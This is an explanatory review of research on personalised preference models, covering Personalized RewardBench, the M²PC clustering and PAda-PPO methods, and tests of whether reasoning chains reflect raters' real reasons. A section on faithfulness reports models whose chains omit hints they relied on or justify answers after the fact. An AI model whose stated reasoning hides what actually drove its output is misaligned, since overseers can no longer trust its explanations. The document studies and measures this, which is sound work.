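*Personalized RewardBench*, a different test from PersonalRewardBench, is designed to stop preference models from scoring well just by recognising good replies. Both replies in each pair are meant to be good, but only one is right for the user.

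The questions come from LaMP-QA, where users also explained in detail what they needed. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two replies to each question, both up to 100 words long and based on the user's past posts. It was told to cover the listed points in one reply and avoid them in the other.

Human annotators checked all 2,830 pairs. On the users' points, the preferred replies averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. On factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred replies averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. Personal fit is therefore the main difference between the replies, but the rejected ones are also somewhat worse in general.

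In one published pair, for example, a doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred reply recommends talking openly with the supervisor, and the rejected one suggests changing the focus of the research. The student's list does include communication with the supervisor. But the rejected reply also fails to answer the question, so a reader who knew nothing about the student could still pick the preferred reply.

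This overlap helps to explain why models do well without any information about the user. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74% depending on the topic, GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%, and Gemini-3-Flash did better than both, with a peak of 76%. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, scored 61% to 65%, so the two kinds of reply also differ slightly in style.

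Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the list of what the user wanted. High accuracy was partly to be expected, because the same list had guided the writing of the replies. Still, the result suggests that models can reliably apply the right rubric when given it, and that inferring the rubric is the hard part.

Adding users' past posts to the prompt made general preference models less accurate. Accuracy improved when a separate model first turned the posts and the current question into a list of what the user probably wanted, often beyond what the models achieved without any history. This supports the order of steps in P-GenRM, which writes the rubric before it scores a reply.

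Results were less consistent for fine-tuned models. Adding a written persona raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model by one to three percentage points but lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter one by about the same amount. Without a persona, the smaller model was 69% to 71% accurate, which was better than every fine-tuned model with a persona.

The benchmark is also a rough guide to which preference model will produce a better chatbot. Across six models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting replies was 0.26 when the preference model picked the best of 16 replies, and 0.37 when it provided the reward for training the chatbot with PPO. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench were lower, from 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are too few for a firm comparison. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy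 produced the second-best replies under both methods.

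## How to group raters without labels and train against group models

A developer who has only one conversation per person, as in ESConv, can't build a profile from past choices. Fu and colleagues look for a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. They sort users into two groups, train a model for each group, and use the two models to guide reinforcement learning.

The researchers went beyond reasoning chains because fine-tuning on the chains still mixes everyone's ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, which can preserve the majority's pattern.

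Users don't say which group they belong to, so a deployed system would have to sort them without labels. Fu and colleagues call their method for doing this Majority-Minority Preference-Aware Clustering (M²PC).

### Sorting by perplexity

M²PC relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The calculation takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, averages these values, reverses the sign and raises e to the result:

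perplexity = e^(−mean log-probability)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two tokens of an answer, the mean log-probability is −1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

The method has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the fine-tuned model, one for the majority and one for the minority.
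2. Compute both copies' perplexity on each user's dialogue, and assign the user to the copy with the lower value.
3. Retrain each copy on the dialogues assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

Suppose the tokens of a user's conversation have a mean log-probability of −2.1 under the majority copy and −1.9 under the minority copy. The perplexities are 8.2 and 6.7, so the user goes in the minority group. Retraining then makes the minority copy better at predicting this conversation, so the user will probably stay in that group in the next round.

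This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models to unlabelled groups. Many versions give each user a probability of belonging to each group, but M²PC assigns each user to just one of the two groups.

The four steps can't start from two identical copies, because both have the same perplexity on every text. Something else must first make the copies differ.

### The starting groups come from the ratings

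That first difference comes from the earlier 60% rule, which splits users by their share of high scores. Fu and colleagues take the minority conversations in the training data and randomly draw an equal number of majority ones, about 190 of each judging by the dataset's proportions. They then randomly divide each set into 20 clusters of roughly ten conversations.

M²PC moves whole clusters between the two copies, based on the average perplexity of the users in each cluster, so an unusual user goes wherever the rest of the cluster goes. Suppose nine of the ten conversations in a cluster have a perplexity of 6.7 under the majority copy and 8.2 under the minority copy, and the tenth has 8.2 and 6.7. The averages are 6.85 and 8.05, so all ten go to the majority copy.

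The method is only partly unsupervised. The users' ratings decide which conversations start in the same cluster, and no cluster starts with a mixture of majority and minority users. Fu and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the reassignment uses perplexity instead of a fixed rule.

In their best run, the clusters went from 20 in each group to 23 in the majority and 17 in the minority. They take this as a sign that M²PC brings together users with similar preferences. But they filled the clusters at random, so users in a cluster share, by design, only which side of the 60% line they fall on. Someone who wanted comfort and someone who wanted advice could easily be in the same cluster and move between groups together.

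A stricter test would fill the starting clusters with users from both groups and check whether M²PC still separated them. A developer could also assign users one at a time, which would let an unusual person leave a cluster, though perplexity measured on one conversation is noisier than perplexity measured on ten.

### What the group models gain and lose

The table shows macro F1 on the validation data before and after M²PC for three versions of Llama-3-8B. The last column shows F1 on the majority's low ratings.

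| Version | Minority | Majority | All users | Majority's low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.32 → 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| UCoT prompt | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.00 |
| UCoT prompt and CoPeR targets | 0.41 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.76 | 0.21 → 0.08 |

In the middle row, the UCoT prompt raised macro F1 by 0.20 for all users together, even though the score rose only slightly for the minority and fell for the majority. Something other than better prediction within each group must have contributed to the overall gain.

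Most of that rise can come from knowing which group a person is in. On the counts that Fu and colleagues give for the whole dataset, a program that predicted "low" for every minority rating and "high" for every majority rating, without reading the conversation, would have a macro F1 of 0.78. That is higher than the score of any of the three versions. The overall figures are therefore not evidence that the group models can distinguish good replies from bad ones.

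Results within each group are more informative. With CoPeR, the minority model's macro F1 is 0.63, higher than the roughly 0.50 expected from random guessing at the right rate, so the model seems to have some skill. The majority model has very little, since its CoPeR version scores 0.51 and always predicting "high" would score about 0.48. The UCoT version scores 0.48 and identifies none of the majority's low ratings.

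Majority users supply about 35% of the low ratings in the dataset. Judging by the F1 scores, the CoPeR version found roughly three in ten of these before M²PC and one in twenty afterwards. A developer who uses the predictor to find unhappy users would miss nearly all of those in the majority.

The size of this loss is uncertain because a second table, which compares different numbers of clusters, lists the same starting model with an F1 of 0.11 on the majority's low ratings instead of 0.21. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 0.11 is the right starting point, the fall to 0.08 is small, and the model was already poor at finding these ratings.

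The same table shows how much the choice of run matters. Fu and colleagues started with 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 clusters per group and reported five iterations for each, giving 25 results. Overall macro F1 stayed between 0.70 and 0.76, while macro F1 for the minority ranged from 0.47 to 0.65 and averaged 0.57. The 0.63 figure comes from the iteration with the best overall result, chosen on the same validation data, so 0.57 is a more cautious estimate.

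Repeating the assignment and retraining also added little. The first iteration raised overall macro F1 from about 0.53 to an average of 0.73 across the five settings, and the average was 0.72 after the fifth iteration. The benefit seems to come mainly from training two models on groups that the ratings had already separated. A developer who has ratings for each user could probably skip M²PC and train on those groups directly.

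It would also help to know how a single model performs when trained on the same balanced sample, which Fu and colleagues don't report. Drawing equal numbers of conversations from each group raises the share of low ratings from 19% to about 36%, which would make any model predict "low" more often. Part of the minority's gain could therefore come from the balancing.

### Small subgroups within the minority

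Two groups may still be too few, since people can be dissatisfied for different reasons. Fu and colleagues checked whether the group models work for smaller sets of users by dividing each group into up to 20 subgroups. They did this by applying k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, to the models' internal representations of the conversations. They counted a small subgroup as well served if its weighted F1 was higher than the average weighted F1 of the two largest subgroups.

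In the CoPeR version, 12 of the minority's 18 smaller subgroups passed this test. But three others had a weighted F1 of 0.20 to 0.34, compared with 0.70 and 0.61 for the two largest. In the other two versions, some minority subgroups scored 0.00. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that M²PC doesn't model some minority subgroups well.

The subgroups are too small to support much more than that. The table gives their sizes as numbers of users, but the sizes add up to 766 for the CoPeR version, and the validation data has only about 130 conversations. The sizes are probably counts of rated exchanges, in which case many minority subgroups contain only two to five ratings, perhaps from a single person.

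In a subgroup with two ratings, a model that is right 70% of the time gets a perfect score about half the time. A score of 0.53 on three ratings may also reflect no skill, because a program that always predicted "low" would get that score if two of the three were low. The perfect scores and the zeros could easily be chance, so a developer would need many more ratings per subgroup to find out whose ratings the model predicts poorly.

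### Whether the true ratings affected the sorting

The validation results also depend on how M²PC assigned each validation user to a group. If the text it used contained the user's true ratings, the assignment would reveal part of the answer, a problem called label leakage.

A single token could determine which copy a conversation is assigned to. Suppose the two copies predict a 350-token text equally well, except that the minority copy gives the final score of 2 a probability of 0.40 and the majority copy gives it 0.05. The minority copy's perplexity could then be 7.39 and the majority copy's 7.43. M²PC picks the lower value however small the gap, so the conversation goes to the minority copy, which is also more likely to predict "low". Including the CoPeR chain would make the leak worse, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote each chain to explain the true score.

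The paper is unclear about whether the text used to sort users into groups included their ratings. In the diagram of the method, that text is the conversation plus the UCoT prompt, without the rating. But in the equations, Fu and colleagues use the same symbol for it as for the text that retrains the models, which must include ratings for the models to learn to predict them. The routing step in their code, which they say is public, should show which text they used. Until someone checks it, the validation gains may be inflated.

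The published scores give indirect evidence of the share of low ratings in a group, because weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. For the CoPeR minority after M²PC, 0.70 = w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.46, so the share of low ratings, w, is about 71%. In the validation data as a whole, it is about 18%.

The ratings probably affected how M²PC formed this group, either through the text or through the 60% rule. If they didn't, perplexity separated satisfied from dissatisfied people remarkably well, given that only about a third of the CoPeR-trained model's "low" predictions on the test data were correct.

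Each user's dialogue may also include messages written after the rated reply, such as thanks or a complaint. These could help M²PC sort users without explicit ratings, but a system that has to predict the rating before the user responds wouldn't have them.

The same calculation suggests that the minority group isn't the same before and after M²PC. For the version with the base prompt, the share of low ratings falls from about 63% to 46%, too large a drop to come from rounding. The "before" and "after" figures for each group may therefore partly compare different people.

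Removing the ratings from the text would fix the leak, but perplexity would still depend on every token, so it would reflect a conversation's topic, spelling and style as well as anything related to satisfaction. If the minority's training conversations happened to include more about job loss, M²PC might assign other people who had lost their jobs to the minority copy, whatever they thought of the support.

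For a fair test, a developer should sort each user into a group using only text from before the reply in question, then report how often the result agrees with the 60% rule. If each group model simply predicted its group's usual rating, the overall macro F1 on the dataset's counts would be 0.74 with 95% of each group sorted correctly, but only 0.62 with 80%. Fu and colleagues don't report their sorting accuracy.

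### Using the group models in reinforcement learning

The last stage, preference-adaptive PPO (PAda-PPO), trains one model for everyone but uses the two group models as references. Training starts from the fine-tuned model and handles each conversation as follows:

1. Compute both group models' perplexity on the input, and choose the one with the lower value as the reference.
2. Have the model being trained write its output, ending with a score.
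3. Give the usual reward of +1 for the right score or −1 for a wrong one.
4. Subtract a penalty at each token, equal to 0.2 times the KL divergence from the chosen reference.

The reward is calculated the same way for all users, so only the penalty treats minority users differently. In the earlier example of a help-seeker who will give a low rating, the penalty for predicting "low" fell from 0.35 to 0.05 when the reference model already favoured "low", as a minority model might.

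Group models can increase the penalty for correctly predicting a low rating from a dissatisfied person in the majority. The majority model has trained mostly on satisfied users, so it may give "high" a probability of, say, 97%. Predicting "low" with 90% confidence would then incur a penalty of 0.57, more than with a single shared reference. The same applies to a minority user whom the system puts in the wrong group.

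Sorting affects training, but it isn't clear that it affects the finished model's predictions. In Fu and colleagues' equations, the trained model's probabilities depend on the user's group, but none of the prompts they print contains a group label. If the model receives only the conversation, it must predict the same probabilities for a majority user and a minority user who write the same messages. It can then use what it learned about the minority only when the text suggests which group the user is in.

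A developer could avoid this limit by adding the group to the prompt, or by keeping two separate models and sorting users when they arrive. Both options need accurate sorting after deployment as well as during training.

### Group references helped in two of three versions

The table compares PAda-PPO with ordinary PPO by macro F1 on the test data, with F1 on low ratings in brackets.

| Version | Fine-tuning only | PPO | PAda-PPO |
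|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.53 (0.24) | 0.55 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.29) |
| UCoT prompt | 0.56 (0.27) | 0.55 (0.22) | 0.61 (0.36) |
| UCoT prompt and CoPeR targets | 0.58 (0.30) | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.59 (0.33) |

PAda-PPO helped most clearly with the UCoT prompt. Ordinary PPO made the UCoT model worse at predicting low ratings, as one would expect if the shared reference favoured the majority, and PAda-PPO more than reversed that decline. But with CoPeR, ordinary PPO improved F1 on low ratings, and PAda-PPO did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

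The complete method, which uses both reasoning chains and group references, has a macro F1 of 0.59, below the 0.61 that Fu and colleagues achieved with either one alone. A developer who wants written reasons could use the chains with ordinary PPO and avoid building group models. One who needs only a score could use the UCoT prompt with PAda-PPO.

Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise in the chains that GPT-4.1-mini wrote. They argue that when a chain points to a different rating from the user's group model, the conflict increases the KL penalty and destabilises training.

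This is plausible, partly because the chains are long. The penalty applies to every token, so small differences can add up. If a chain has 150 tokens and the average divergence is 0.05 per token, the total penalty is 150 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.5, which is comparable to the difference of 2 between a right and a wrong score. Much of that penalty might come from wording that has nothing to do with what the user thinks. A model that outputs only a score has far fewer tokens to penalise, so the reference acts more directly on its prediction.

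But noisy chains didn't stop ordinary PPO from improving the same version, and the 0.02 gap is small enough to be due to chance. Fu and colleagues could check their explanation by recording the penalty separately for conversations where the chain and the group model disagree, and by repeating the training with other seeds.

The 0.06 advantage with the UCoT prompt is less likely to be chance, but it is far smaller than the 0.20 gain from M²PC on the validation data. The two figures measure different things, because PAda-PPO produces one model while M²PC produces two and picks one for each user. Fu and colleagues give no test results for the two M²PC models. Such results would show whether the large validation gains also appear on conversations that were not used to choose the best iteration.

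They also don't report PAda-PPO's results separately for minority and majority users. F1 on low ratings doesn't measure how well the method predicts minority users' ratings, because about a third of the low ratings come from the majority and over a third of the minority's ratings are high. The test results therefore show that group references can improve the prediction of low ratings, but they don't show whether minority users benefit.

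A developer who wants to try PAda-PPO should include a control in which the two reference models train on random halves of the users. Training on separate data can change a reference model in ways unrelated to users' preferences, for instance by adding rounds of fine-tuning. If the random halves work just as well, the improvement doesn't come from separating the majority from the minority.

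## How to check that a chain gives the rater's real reasons

When a help-seeker gave two stars to the reply that asked about their lost job, GPT-4.1-mini explained the rating by a lack of empathy. A developer who wants to rely on such an explanation has three things to find out:

- whether a model that writes these chains predicts ratings correctly
- whether its predictions depend on the chains
- whether the rater really had the reason in the chain

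Passing one of these checks doesn't mean a chain would pass the others. A model might predict the two-star rating from the length of the reply, then write about empathy because most of its training chains did. Another might base its prediction on a lack of empathy when the help-seeker actually found the question too personal. The help-seeker might also agree with a chain that had no effect on the prediction.

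### What the quality figures for CoPeR chains measure

Training on CoPeR chains raised macro F1 so little that the gain could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues computed two statistics on the training set to assess the chains themselves.

Strategy accuracy is the share of chains that name the same supporter strategy as the dataset's label. It was 63.44%, compared with about 14% for random guesses among seven strategies. Logical accuracy is the share of chains whose third step, on whether the support matched the help-seeker's intent, is consistent with the score. Fu and colleagues count "matched" as consistent with four or five stars, "partially matched" with two or three, and "did not match" with one. Logical accuracy was 74.16%. On the validation set, strategy accuracy was 61.04% and logical accuracy was 77.23%.

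The logical accuracy is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4.1-mini knew each score when it wrote the chain. About 81% of the scores in the dataset are also fours or fives, so a program that always wrote "matched" would be consistent about 81% of the time without reading the conversations.

The rule also assumes that everyone gives a high score when the support matches what they wanted. A strict rater may get exactly that support and still give three stars, and the rule would count a chain that described this correctly as illogical. Since the minority in ESConv is mostly harsh scorers, the rule may reject accurate chains more often for them than for other raters.

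Neither figure uses any evidence about why the help-seeker gave the score, and a chain's consistency doesn't provide that evidence either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain looks the same whether a model reasoned step by step or justified its answer afterwards. By design, GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the CoPeR chains afterwards.

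The two figures can miss reasons that the dialogue doesn't support, such as the academic pressure cited in one chain. The supporter suggested that the help-seeker's holiday stay with family might create some stress, and the help-seeker gave one star. GPT-4.1-mini attributed the rating to the supporter's failure to address academic pressure, which nobody in the printed dialogue had mentioned. The help-seeker may just as well have disliked the suggestion that a pleasant visit might be stressful.

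Fu and colleagues list this chain as unacceptable, and it fails both of their measures. It labels the supporter's strategy as a question when the dataset labels it "reflection of feelings", and it pairs a partial match with a one-star rating. If GPT-4.1-mini had written "reflection of feelings" and "did not match", the chain would have passed both measures even though it still mentioned the academic pressure.

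Fu and colleagues didn't ask outside annotators to judge the chains because annotators have no direct access to the help-seeker's thoughts. That is a good reason not to let annotators confirm an explanation, but they could still have rejected some, since anyone who read the dialogue could have noticed that academic pressure wasn't in it. Fu and colleagues propose to collect users' own explanations, which would provide the missing evidence about their real reasons.

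### More accurate answers, less consistent chains

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares chains of this kind with alternatives on two much larger datasets, Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA. The researchers trained models to answer from a given point of view, an ability known as steerable pluralism. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model decides whether a value such as autonomy supports an action, opposes it or could do either. In OpinionQA, it predicts the most common answer to a survey question within a US demographic group.

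The researchers compared five approaches. The simplest only prompted the model to reason step by step, and another fine-tuned it on answers without chains. Two more fine-tuned it on chains followed by answers. One of these used justifications that the researchers describe as human-written, and the other used synthetic ones from GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, the researchers gave it the correct one and had it write a justification for that answer, much as in CoPeR. The last approach was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the chain.

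To test the chains, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question and the chain but not the point of view. They counted a chain as faithful if Claude chose the same answer as the model that wrote the chain. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with Value Kaleidoscope first and OpinionQA second.

| Approach | Accuracy | Chains that led Claude to the same answer |
|---|---|---|
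| Prompt only | 62.4%, 53.5% | 77.1%, 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 77.1%, 67.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning on human-written chains | 78.7%, – | 82.2%, – |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic chains | 76.9%, 65.8% | 89.6%, 94.6% |
| RLVR | 81.1%, 72.3% | 77.3%, 70.3% |

Of the trained models, the one trained with RLVR gave the most accurate answers and the one trained on synthetic chains gave the least accurate. The order was reversed for agreement between chain and answer, so a developer who chose the model whose chains best fit its answers would have picked the least accurate of them.

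Synthetic chains also did slightly worse than training on answers alone, on both datasets and with a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers suspect that the answer makes up too little of the training loss when chains are long, often 100 to 200 tokens, compared with 20 to 40 for the human-written chains. In CoPeR, the answer is also a small share of the loss. Fu and colleagues found a small gain from their chains, but on a far smaller test set than the roughly 22,000 and 9,000 examples in this study.

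Despite its name, the faithfulness test measures whether a reader can work out the answer from the chain, so a model that picked an answer first and then wrote a clear justification for it would pass.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan argue that RLVR chains do poorly on this test because they present several points of view, which makes their conclusions harder to identify. All 20 of the failed Value Kaleidoscope chains they read discussed more than one side. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one printed example the model's answer contradicts its chain. The chain concludes that autonomy supports diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, "but with some reservations", yet the model answers "oppose", which counts as correct. The explanation is also untested on OpinionQA, the only dataset where agreement was clearly lower after RLVR than with prompting alone.

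The researchers also ran 2,000 chains per method and dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool. On Value Kaleidoscope, it flagged 10.05% of the RLVR chains, 7.75% of those from the prompted model and 4.40% of those from the model trained on human-written chains. Nearly all the flags were for violence, which is hard to avoid when discussing trolley problems. On OpinionQA, it flagged 0.15% of RLVR chains and none from the other methods. These results suggest that abusive language is not a major problem, but the tool would miss stereotypes expressed in polite language.

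### Reasons that belong to the group

Stereotypes are a particular risk in a task like OpinionQA. The correct answer for "liberal" is whatever most liberals chose, so even a model with a perfect score would be wrong about liberals who chose differently, and its chain would attribute the majority's reasons to them.

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) prompted four language models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 demographic groups and compared their answers with those of 3,200 people. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what members wrote about themselves. For instance, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

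The models' answers also varied less than people's. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while the participants' accounts included a person who uses both "he" and "they". In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't bring its range of meanings up to the human level, even at a setting where the text became incoherent.

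The evidence is weaker for ratings. The tasks closest to explaining a rating were the annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. On these, the models didn't sound more like outsiders, but their answers still varied too little. The study also predates current models, though Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expect the problems to persist as long as models learn mainly to predict likely text without information about who wrote it.

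Labels that aren't demographic can also have this effect, as the chain about academic pressure suggests. A developer can test for this by removing the problem label and generating the chain again. If the reason disappears, it came from the label, not from anything the person wrote.

### Reasoning models and disagreement

A model can also flatten differences between raters without any group label, by assuming that everyone would judge an item the same way. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of annotators would apply a label. The data covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They tested ordinary chat models with and without chain-of-thought, and compared them with DeepSeek-R1 models, which write long chains and get their reasoning ability from RLVR.

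On items where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the R1 models beat the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Chain-of-thought helped the chat models in 70% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the R1 models had mixed results against the chat models. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something people would apply uniformly, while V3's output took people's different backgrounds into account.

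None of these models was good at the task. On the divided items, a program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 points. For chatbot replies, chat models were off by an average of 27 points without chain-of-thought and 20 with it, and R1 models by 24. ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on human labels, was off by 9 points. But on randomly chosen items from the same data, its predictions had almost no correlation with where people disagreed, so it may have given an answer near the middle for every item.

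These results are consistent with the success of RLVR in the steerable-pluralism study, where the prompt named the point of view and the reward came from the task itself. The R1 models had to estimate a range of views, and their RLVR training had focused on problems with one right answer, such as mathematics and code. Using reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions about individual raters is therefore more promising than relying on a general reasoning model.

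### Whether the prediction depends on the chain

A researcher has to change a chain to find out whether it affects a prediction. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) placed a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It counted the output as faithful only if the argument changed the reasoning or the answer, and if the model explained any departure from its earlier position. Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of outputs failed.

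Most failures occurred because a model changed its position without explaining why, for instance by silently correcting the flawed argument, so the models didn't necessarily ignore their reasoning half of the time. The pass rate was 24% for writing code but 70% for legal questions, where several positions are defensible. Explaining a rating is probably more like answering the legal questions, though Han and colleagues didn't test it.

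Two of their findings matter for personalised models. Accuracy had no significant relationship with faithfulness once they controlled for the model and task, so good predictions don't show that the chains are faithful. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate in both model families where they could make the comparison, from 60% to 46% and from 61% to 51%. A developer who trains in this order, as Fu and colleagues do, should test the chains again after reinforcement learning.

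A chain can also leave out a factor that the prediction relied on. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models relied on a hint, but this appeared in their chains less than 20% of the time. A satisfaction model could similarly rely on the length of a reply without this appearing in its chain.

Editing the text is the easiest way to test whether an answer depends on the chain, but it can exaggerate that dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had small Qwen3 models look up a series of invented facts. When they edited one written step, the 4-billion-parameter model switched to the answer implied by the edit in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run where the step was different, the model switched in 76.9%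 of cases. They recommend treating results from text edits as upper bounds.

The difference matters most if the developer wants to know how the model normally reaches its predictions. If the developer wants to let raters correct a chain, the text edit is the more relevant test, because raters will be editing the text.

Damaging a chain's layout can also change the output, regardless of the chain's content. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to join a conversation, found that this effect greatly inflates estimates of how much a model depends on its reasoning. The study addressed this by comparing real reasoning with neutral filler text.

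### Four checks for a personalised chain

A developer can combine these methods into four checks. The model must write every test chain without seeing the rating, and the developer should report results for minority raters separately.

The first check uses held-out ratings, which played no part in training, to compare the model that writes chains with one that has the same input but outputs only a score. Both models adjust for how strictly each rater scores. Chains meant to improve prediction fail this check if the gain is no larger than the variation between training runs, while those meant only to give people something to read and correct fail if accuracy clearly drops.

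The next test is to swap chains between raters who judged the same reply. The raters in each pair should be about equally strict, and the chains should omit any sentence that gives the score, since the model could copy it. The chains fail if the model predicts a rater's score about as accurately from another person's chain as from the rater's own. If accuracy is 70% with the right chains, 69% after a swap within a demographic group and 60% after a swap between groups, the chains describe groups and contain almost nothing about individuals.

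This check is impossible on ESConv, where only one help-seeker rated each conversation. It is easier with personas built from past choices, because they aren't tied to a particular reply. It is worth doing because many of the SynthesizeMe personas seemed to fit randomly chosen users almost as well as the users they were built for.

In the third check, the developer edits one reason and has the model rewrite everything after it. For the friend who wanted comfort and got the trip reply, changing "wanted comfort" to "wanted advice" should raise the predicted score. The developer should write down the expected direction before running the test. Keeping the later steps would spoil the test, because the fourth step in a CoPeR-style chain already contains the old score.

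The check also needs two control edits, one that rewords the reason without changing its meaning and one that replaces it with neutral filler of similar length. The chain fails if the real edit doesn't move predictions in the expected direction more often than the controls do. If the real edit raises the predicted score in 40% of cases and rewording raises it in 35%, the stated reason has little effect on the prediction. Predictions need to be averaged over many samples because a single sampled score can change by chance.

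Finally, researchers can ask raters to explain their ratings in their own words before they see any chain, so that a fluent explanation can't influence them. Each rater then sees the model's chain next to a decoy that gives a different plausible reason for the same score, and chooses between them without being told which is which. The chains fail if raters choose them no more often than the decoys. With 100 such choices, 55 for the model's chains could easily be chance, while 65 would be fairly good evidence that raters favour them.

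Chains also fail if they regularly leave out the main reason in the raters' own explanations, even when raters prefer them to the decoys. People don't always know why they liked something, and thinking about a judgement may change it, as in the interviews by Blair and colleagues. Asking some raters again a week later would show how stable their reasons are. A chain can't be expected to match a rater's reasons more closely than the rater's two explanations match each other.

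A model that passes the first three checks but fails this one can still be useful for predicting ratings. However, the developer shouldn't present its chains as the rater's reasons or use them to decide what the rater needs.

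## How to weigh personalisation against fairness between groups

A preference model can receive information about every rater and still predict minority raters' preferences badly. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a version of Personal-LLM with 100 simulated users, each with 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. They counted the 15 users with the least common preferences as the minority.

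One study compared a pooled model with three personalised methods. Variational Preference Learning (VPL, from Poddar and colleagues) infers a compact description of a user from some of their choices. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a small extra network to predict a person's preferences from a few examples. For each user ID, P-RLHF learns an embedding, a list of numbers that the model takes as input along with the conversation.

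| Model | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 83.20% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 81.25% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 80.60% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 86.45% |

VPL and GPO were both less accurate for the minority than the pooled model. GPO was slightly more accurate than the pooled model for the majority, but far less accurate than random guessing for the minority. P-RLHF raised minority accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which was still 19 points below its accuracy for the majority. Each minority figure comes from 300 test comparisons and has a standard error of almost three points, so the gaps between groups are far too large to be due to chance.

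Dong and colleagues also find that P-RLHF and separate models for each user protect minority users, while VPL and GPO don't. The two studies are only partly independent, because Dong and colleagues also use a version of Personal-LLM.

Each of the 100 simulated users is a weighted mix of ten existing preference models, which score every reply. With the settings Zhao and colleagues chose, about 96% of such users would have more than 99% of their weight on a single model. The population therefore resembles ten types of user, and the minority probably consists of two or three of those types. Real minority raters are likely to differ more from one another and to choose less consistently.

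### Support rate and why rare preferences are hard to learn

Zhao and colleagues identify minority users by their support rate. For each of a user's comparisons, they calculate the share of other users who would rank the two replies the same way, then average these shares. If the shares for a user's four comparisons are 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, that user's support rate is 50%.

In DSP, the other dataset, each of 500 simulated users prefers one of five writing styles, and the support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style. Of these users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of the three minority styles.

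The slope of a straight line fitted to the users' results measures how strongly accuracy depends on support rate. For the pooled model on Personal-LLM, the slope is 0.77, so accuracy is on average about 7.7 points lower for a user whose support rate is 10 points lower. A pooled model will always have a positive slope, because it ranks replies roughly as most people do and the support rate measures how well that ranking fits the user. P-RLHF reduces the slope only to 0.52.

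A user embedding lets the model give different raters different scores, where a pooled model gives everyone the same compromise score. But the model learns a user's embedding from only 20 comparisons, while the rest of the model learns from all 2,000 training comparisons, of which 1,700 come from the majority. If majority users never choose a reply for its poetic style, the model gets little training in recognising that style, and an embedding can't give weight to a feature that the model doesn't detect.

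This also explains how a model can do worse than chance. Each comparison in DSP is between the user's preferred style and another chosen at random. A model that always ranked the academic style first and the business style second would be right only 25% of the time on average for the three minority styles, which is not much worse than the pooled model's 31%.

### Giving the minority's comparisons more weight

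Reweighting is the simplest remedy. The developer multiplies the loss on each minority comparison by a weight w:

loss = (sum of majority losses) + w × (sum of minority losses)

Zhao and colleagues tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With a weight of 1.3, a minority that supplies 15% of the comparisons has 19% of the total weight. In a pooled model, the extra weight only shifts the compromise between the groups. In the 80/20 example, a weight of 1.3 would lower the predicted chance that a rater prefers A from 74% to 70%, and lowering it to 50% would take a weight of 4.

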